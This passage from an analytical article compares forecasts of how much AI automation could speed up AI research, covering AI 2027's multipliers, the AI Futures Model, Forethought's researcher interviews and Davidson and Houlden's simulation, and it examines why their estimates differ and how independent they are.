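One reply to the critic uses the example of an imaginary AI company with only 300 employees, all of them mediocre and thinking 100 times more slowly than normal. Such a company would surely progress much more slowly than OpenAI with the same chips, so a company with far more, better and faster researchers should progress much faster. This is a weak argument for a very high multiplier, because losing researchers can slow progress much more than gaining them speeds it up. With an elasticity of substitution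 of 0.67 and equal weights for labour and chips, cutting labour 900-fold makes progress 240 times slower, but increasing it 900-fold makes progress only 3.7 times faster.

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, by the same critic, uses a multiplier of 2,500 for the final stage. AI could reach it by choosing experiments that are 10 times better, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding bugs that ruin half of them, and running them with 1/25 of the computing power. Each would be a remarkable achievement. Halving each factor would reduce the multiplier to about 160.

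Second Thoughts also doubts that AI could become superhuman at everything without long experience of the real world. When Waymo, Google's self-driving car project, rented a parking lot in San Francisco, its idle cars honked at one another in the middle of the night, which apparently nobody had foreseen. The example is a good reason to doubt that superintelligence in every field would arrive within a year. The need for real-world experience is less of a problem for progress in AI software, since a company can test most improvements on its own computers.

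The multiplier of 5 for the first stage is also open to doubt. Engineers spend much of their time on tasks other than coding, and progress also depends on chips and data. According to Second Thoughts, even automating 80 percent of an engineer's work would therefore speed up AI research by much less than 5 times.

### A slower model from the same forecasters

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, replaced the forecast with its *AI Futures Model*. With Lifland's median assumptions, the new model predicts a superhuman coder at the end of 2031, about five years later than the old model did. Two of those years come from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before that stage.

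Part of that change comes from correcting mistakes. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research productivity, software improved twice as fast forever, even though improvements get harder to find. The old model also had a bug that made the speedup rise too early on the way to the superhuman coder. Another year of the delay comes from including experiment compute, which the old model left out.

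The AI Futures Project asks whether better research taste alone would keep progress accelerating after full automation. In AI 2027, each doubling of the multiplier took about 30 percent less time than the one before. In the new model's median case, each doubling takes 20 percent more time, so progress from taste alone slows down. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent they do so at least as quickly as in AI 2027.

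AI can still reach superintelligence quickly in the new model, because the company keeps adding chips. After adjusting for things the model leaves out, Lifland gave a 30 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within a year of AI automating all coding, and a 60 percent chance within three years. In a 2026 podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he gave a median of two years, with a 20 percent chance that it would take more than about ten.

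Lifland also said in the interview that the most important number for a fast takeoff is how quickly AI's research taste improves as its general ability grows, and that he knew of no published research on it. The AI Futures Project estimates it from how quickly AI has passed through the range of human ability at other tasks. This is better than guessing the multiplier directly, but AI may improve much faster at tasks like chess or coding than at deciding which experiment to run.

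### What five researchers expected

The interviews with AI researchers that Forethought published in 2025 took place in March 2024, before reasoning models and useful coding agents. All five researchers worked or had worked at leading AI companies. They estimated how long a given amount of AI progress would take if there were 30 copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times faster.

| Researcher | Estimate | Speedup |
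|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years of progress in 2, or 30 years in 10 | 1.5 times, rising to 3 |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3, or 10 years in 3 to 4 | 10 times, falling to about 3 |
| 5 | 3 years in 1, or 10 years in 1 to 2 | 3 times, rising to between 5 and 10 |

They disagreed about how fast progress would be and whether it would keep accelerating. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the speedup to grow over time, while researcher 4 expected most of it to fade.

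Most of them named computing power as the main limit. One said that experiments already had to queue for chips, so more researchers would mostly make the queue longer. Small experiments use few chips and are usually limited by coding time, so AI could speed them up a lot. But their results don't always carry over to large models. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers helped GPT-3 and GPT-4, for example, but might not have improved GPT-2.

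The researchers differed most on how much better management of staff and chips would help. One thought it would hardly matter, because companies already plan their use of chips carefully, while another expected it to make projects 10 to 100 times faster. Their answers were also inconsistent. When Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied the gains the researchers expected from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, the average was a factor of 14, but the researchers' direct estimates of the total averaged 5.

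Forethought found the five through its own contacts and thinks their views best represent researchers who expect fairly fast progress. The scenario also assumed that computing power kept growing at its usual rate and that the company got extra chips to run all the copies, so the estimates are probably too high for a software-driven intelligence explosion on a fixed stock of chips.

Other researchers have mostly been asked about dates. Forethought describes interviews that Epoch AI published in 2024 about the tasks that make up AI research and when AI might take them over. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers, and the AI Futures Project cites that survey as an example of how much the wording of a question matters. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but for the automation of every occupation it was 2116. Since wording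 can shift their answers by 69 years, experts probably don't have firm views on something as unfamiliar as a progress multiplier.

### Simulating the first year after full automation

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden's 2025 model for Forethought starts with the same 900-fold increase in research labour as the interviews. To estimate how much faster software would improve at first, they compared several sources:

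| Method | Initial speedup of software progress |
|---|---|
| The five interviews, total speedup | 10 times |
| The five interviews, separate gains multiplied | 28 times |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's Slack poll, with further guesses | 21 times |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of gains, superhuman coder | 5 times |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland's list of gains, superhuman AI researcher | 417 times |
| A simple economic formula | 15 times |

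The formula weights research labour and experiment compute equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of research labour. Making researchers think 30 times faster multiplies the rate of progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies it by only 30^0.3, or 2.8, because they duplicate work. Together, the two changes make progress 15 times faster.

Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a median of 8, which is lower than most of these results. They reasoned that weaker AI systems would have made the easiest improvements by then. Their reasoning is sensible, but the table doesn't show how large the reduction should be.

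They also estimated how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They assumed that developers would train the first fully automated researcher with 10^28 operations. A human brain performs about 10^24 in 30 years of learning, so matching human efficiency would be a 10,000-fold gain. They widened this to a range of 100-fold to a million-fold because both numbers are uncertain.

Software could then become more efficient than the brain. People learn from relatively little data, spend only part of their time studying anything relevant to their work, and have to share what they know through language. Davidson and Houlden guessed how much software could gain by avoiding each such handicap. The guesses multiply to a further gain of 10^4 to 10^14, but the two researchers lowered the top to 10^10 because some of the gains might overlap. The total gain would be 10^6 to 10^16, or 6 to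 16 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

They concede that nobody has documented a gain of this size. The largest they found was about 100-fold over three years, for GPT-2. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so even the middle of their range, 10^11, equals about 22 years of software progress at the recent pace. A thousandfold speedup would achieve that in only eight days.

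The simulation combines these ranges with an r between 0.4 and 3.6. The last column below uses their assumption that half of recent progress came from software, so software has to improve twice as fast to make up for the fixed stock of chips.

| Total AI progress | Time it takes | Probability | Average speedup of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 1 year or less | about 60% | at least 6 times |
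| At least 3 years | 4 months or less | about 40% | at least 18 times |
| At least 10 years | 1 year or less | about 20% | at least 20 times |
| At least 10 years | 4 months or less | about 10% | at least 60 times |

Davidson and Houlden caution against trusting their exact numbers. Their results barely changed when they added the time needed to retrain models, or when they let AI speed up research gradually before full automation. But the limits on software are mostly guesses, and they assume that a company never pauses to check whether its AI is safe, although OpenAI and Anthropic both did so in 2026. They also assume a fixed stock of chips, which understates the speedup, since companies would probably keep buying more.

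### Why 2,000 and 10 can describe the same year

The apparent gap of a factor of a hundred or more between AI 2027 and Davidson and Houlden's model comes mostly from their different baselines. AI 2027 measures the speedup against people working without AI, while Davidson and Houlden measure it against the recent pace of progress.

Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that in AI 2027, the first eight months after the superhuman coder produce about six years of AI progress at the recent pace, and the next five months produce another four. Ten years of progress in 13 months is about 9 times the recent pace, or roughly 18 times for software alone. Their own model gives about a 20 percent chance of progress faster than this.

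The multiplier in AI 2027 rises to 2,000 over those same months because people working without AI would be making almost no progress by then. The conversion depends on Greenblatt's guess about how much extra training computation it takes to turn an average expert into a top one, so the true number could be several times higher or lower. Even so, quoting the 2,000 as a speedup over today's progress probably exaggerates the forecast about a hundredfold.

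### How independent the estimates are

| Source | What goes faster, and compared with what | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, superhuman coder | Software progress, compared with people alone | 5 | Guessed gains |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, superhuman AI researcher | Software progress, compared with people alone | 25 | Answers from 6, 8 and 5 people, with adjustments |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland, superintelligence | Software progress, compared with people alone | 2,000 | The survey of 8 people, extrapolated |
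| FutureSearch, between the second and third stages | Software progress, compared with people alone | about 12 | Judgment of 3 forecasters |
| Forethought, interviews | All AI progress, compared with no automation | 1.5 to 20 | Judgment of 5 researchers |
| Davidson and Houlden, at the start | Software progress, compared with 2020–2024 | 2 to 32, median 8 | The interviews, AI 2027 and a formula |
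| Davidson and Houlden, average over a year | All AI progress, compared with the recent pace | over 3 (60% chance), over 10 (20% chance) | Simulation |

Several of these estimates use the same evidence. Both AI 2027 and Davidson and Houlden's model use the interviews with five researchers, and Davidson and Houlden also used AI 2027's Slack poll and its lists of guessed gains. Apart from a Twitter poll that played a minor role, all the survey evidence comes from at most 19 people, some of whom may have answered more than once. Most were friends or professional contacts of the people who surveyed them.

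The forecasters also influence one another. Lifland commented on drafts of the interviews and of Davidson and Houlden's paper, and Greenblatt reviewed the paper and supplied the guess behind its comparison with AI 2027. Such exchanges probably catch mistakes, but they also make agreement among the forecasters weaker evidence. The FutureSearch forecasters are the most independent of the group, but there were only four, and they answered questions that Kokotajlo and Lifland had framed.

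AI 2027 had AI making software progress 1.5 times faster by early 2026, as Lifland recalled in the AXRP interview. Anthropic's estimates for August and September 2026 were between about 1.5 and 2, so this early forecast was roughly right and perhaps a few months early. That is weak evidence about the multipliers of 250 and 2,000, because most of the gain so far has come from coding and other well-defined tasks. The higher multipliers require AI to be far better than people at choosing experiments, which agents were still doing badly in mid-2026.
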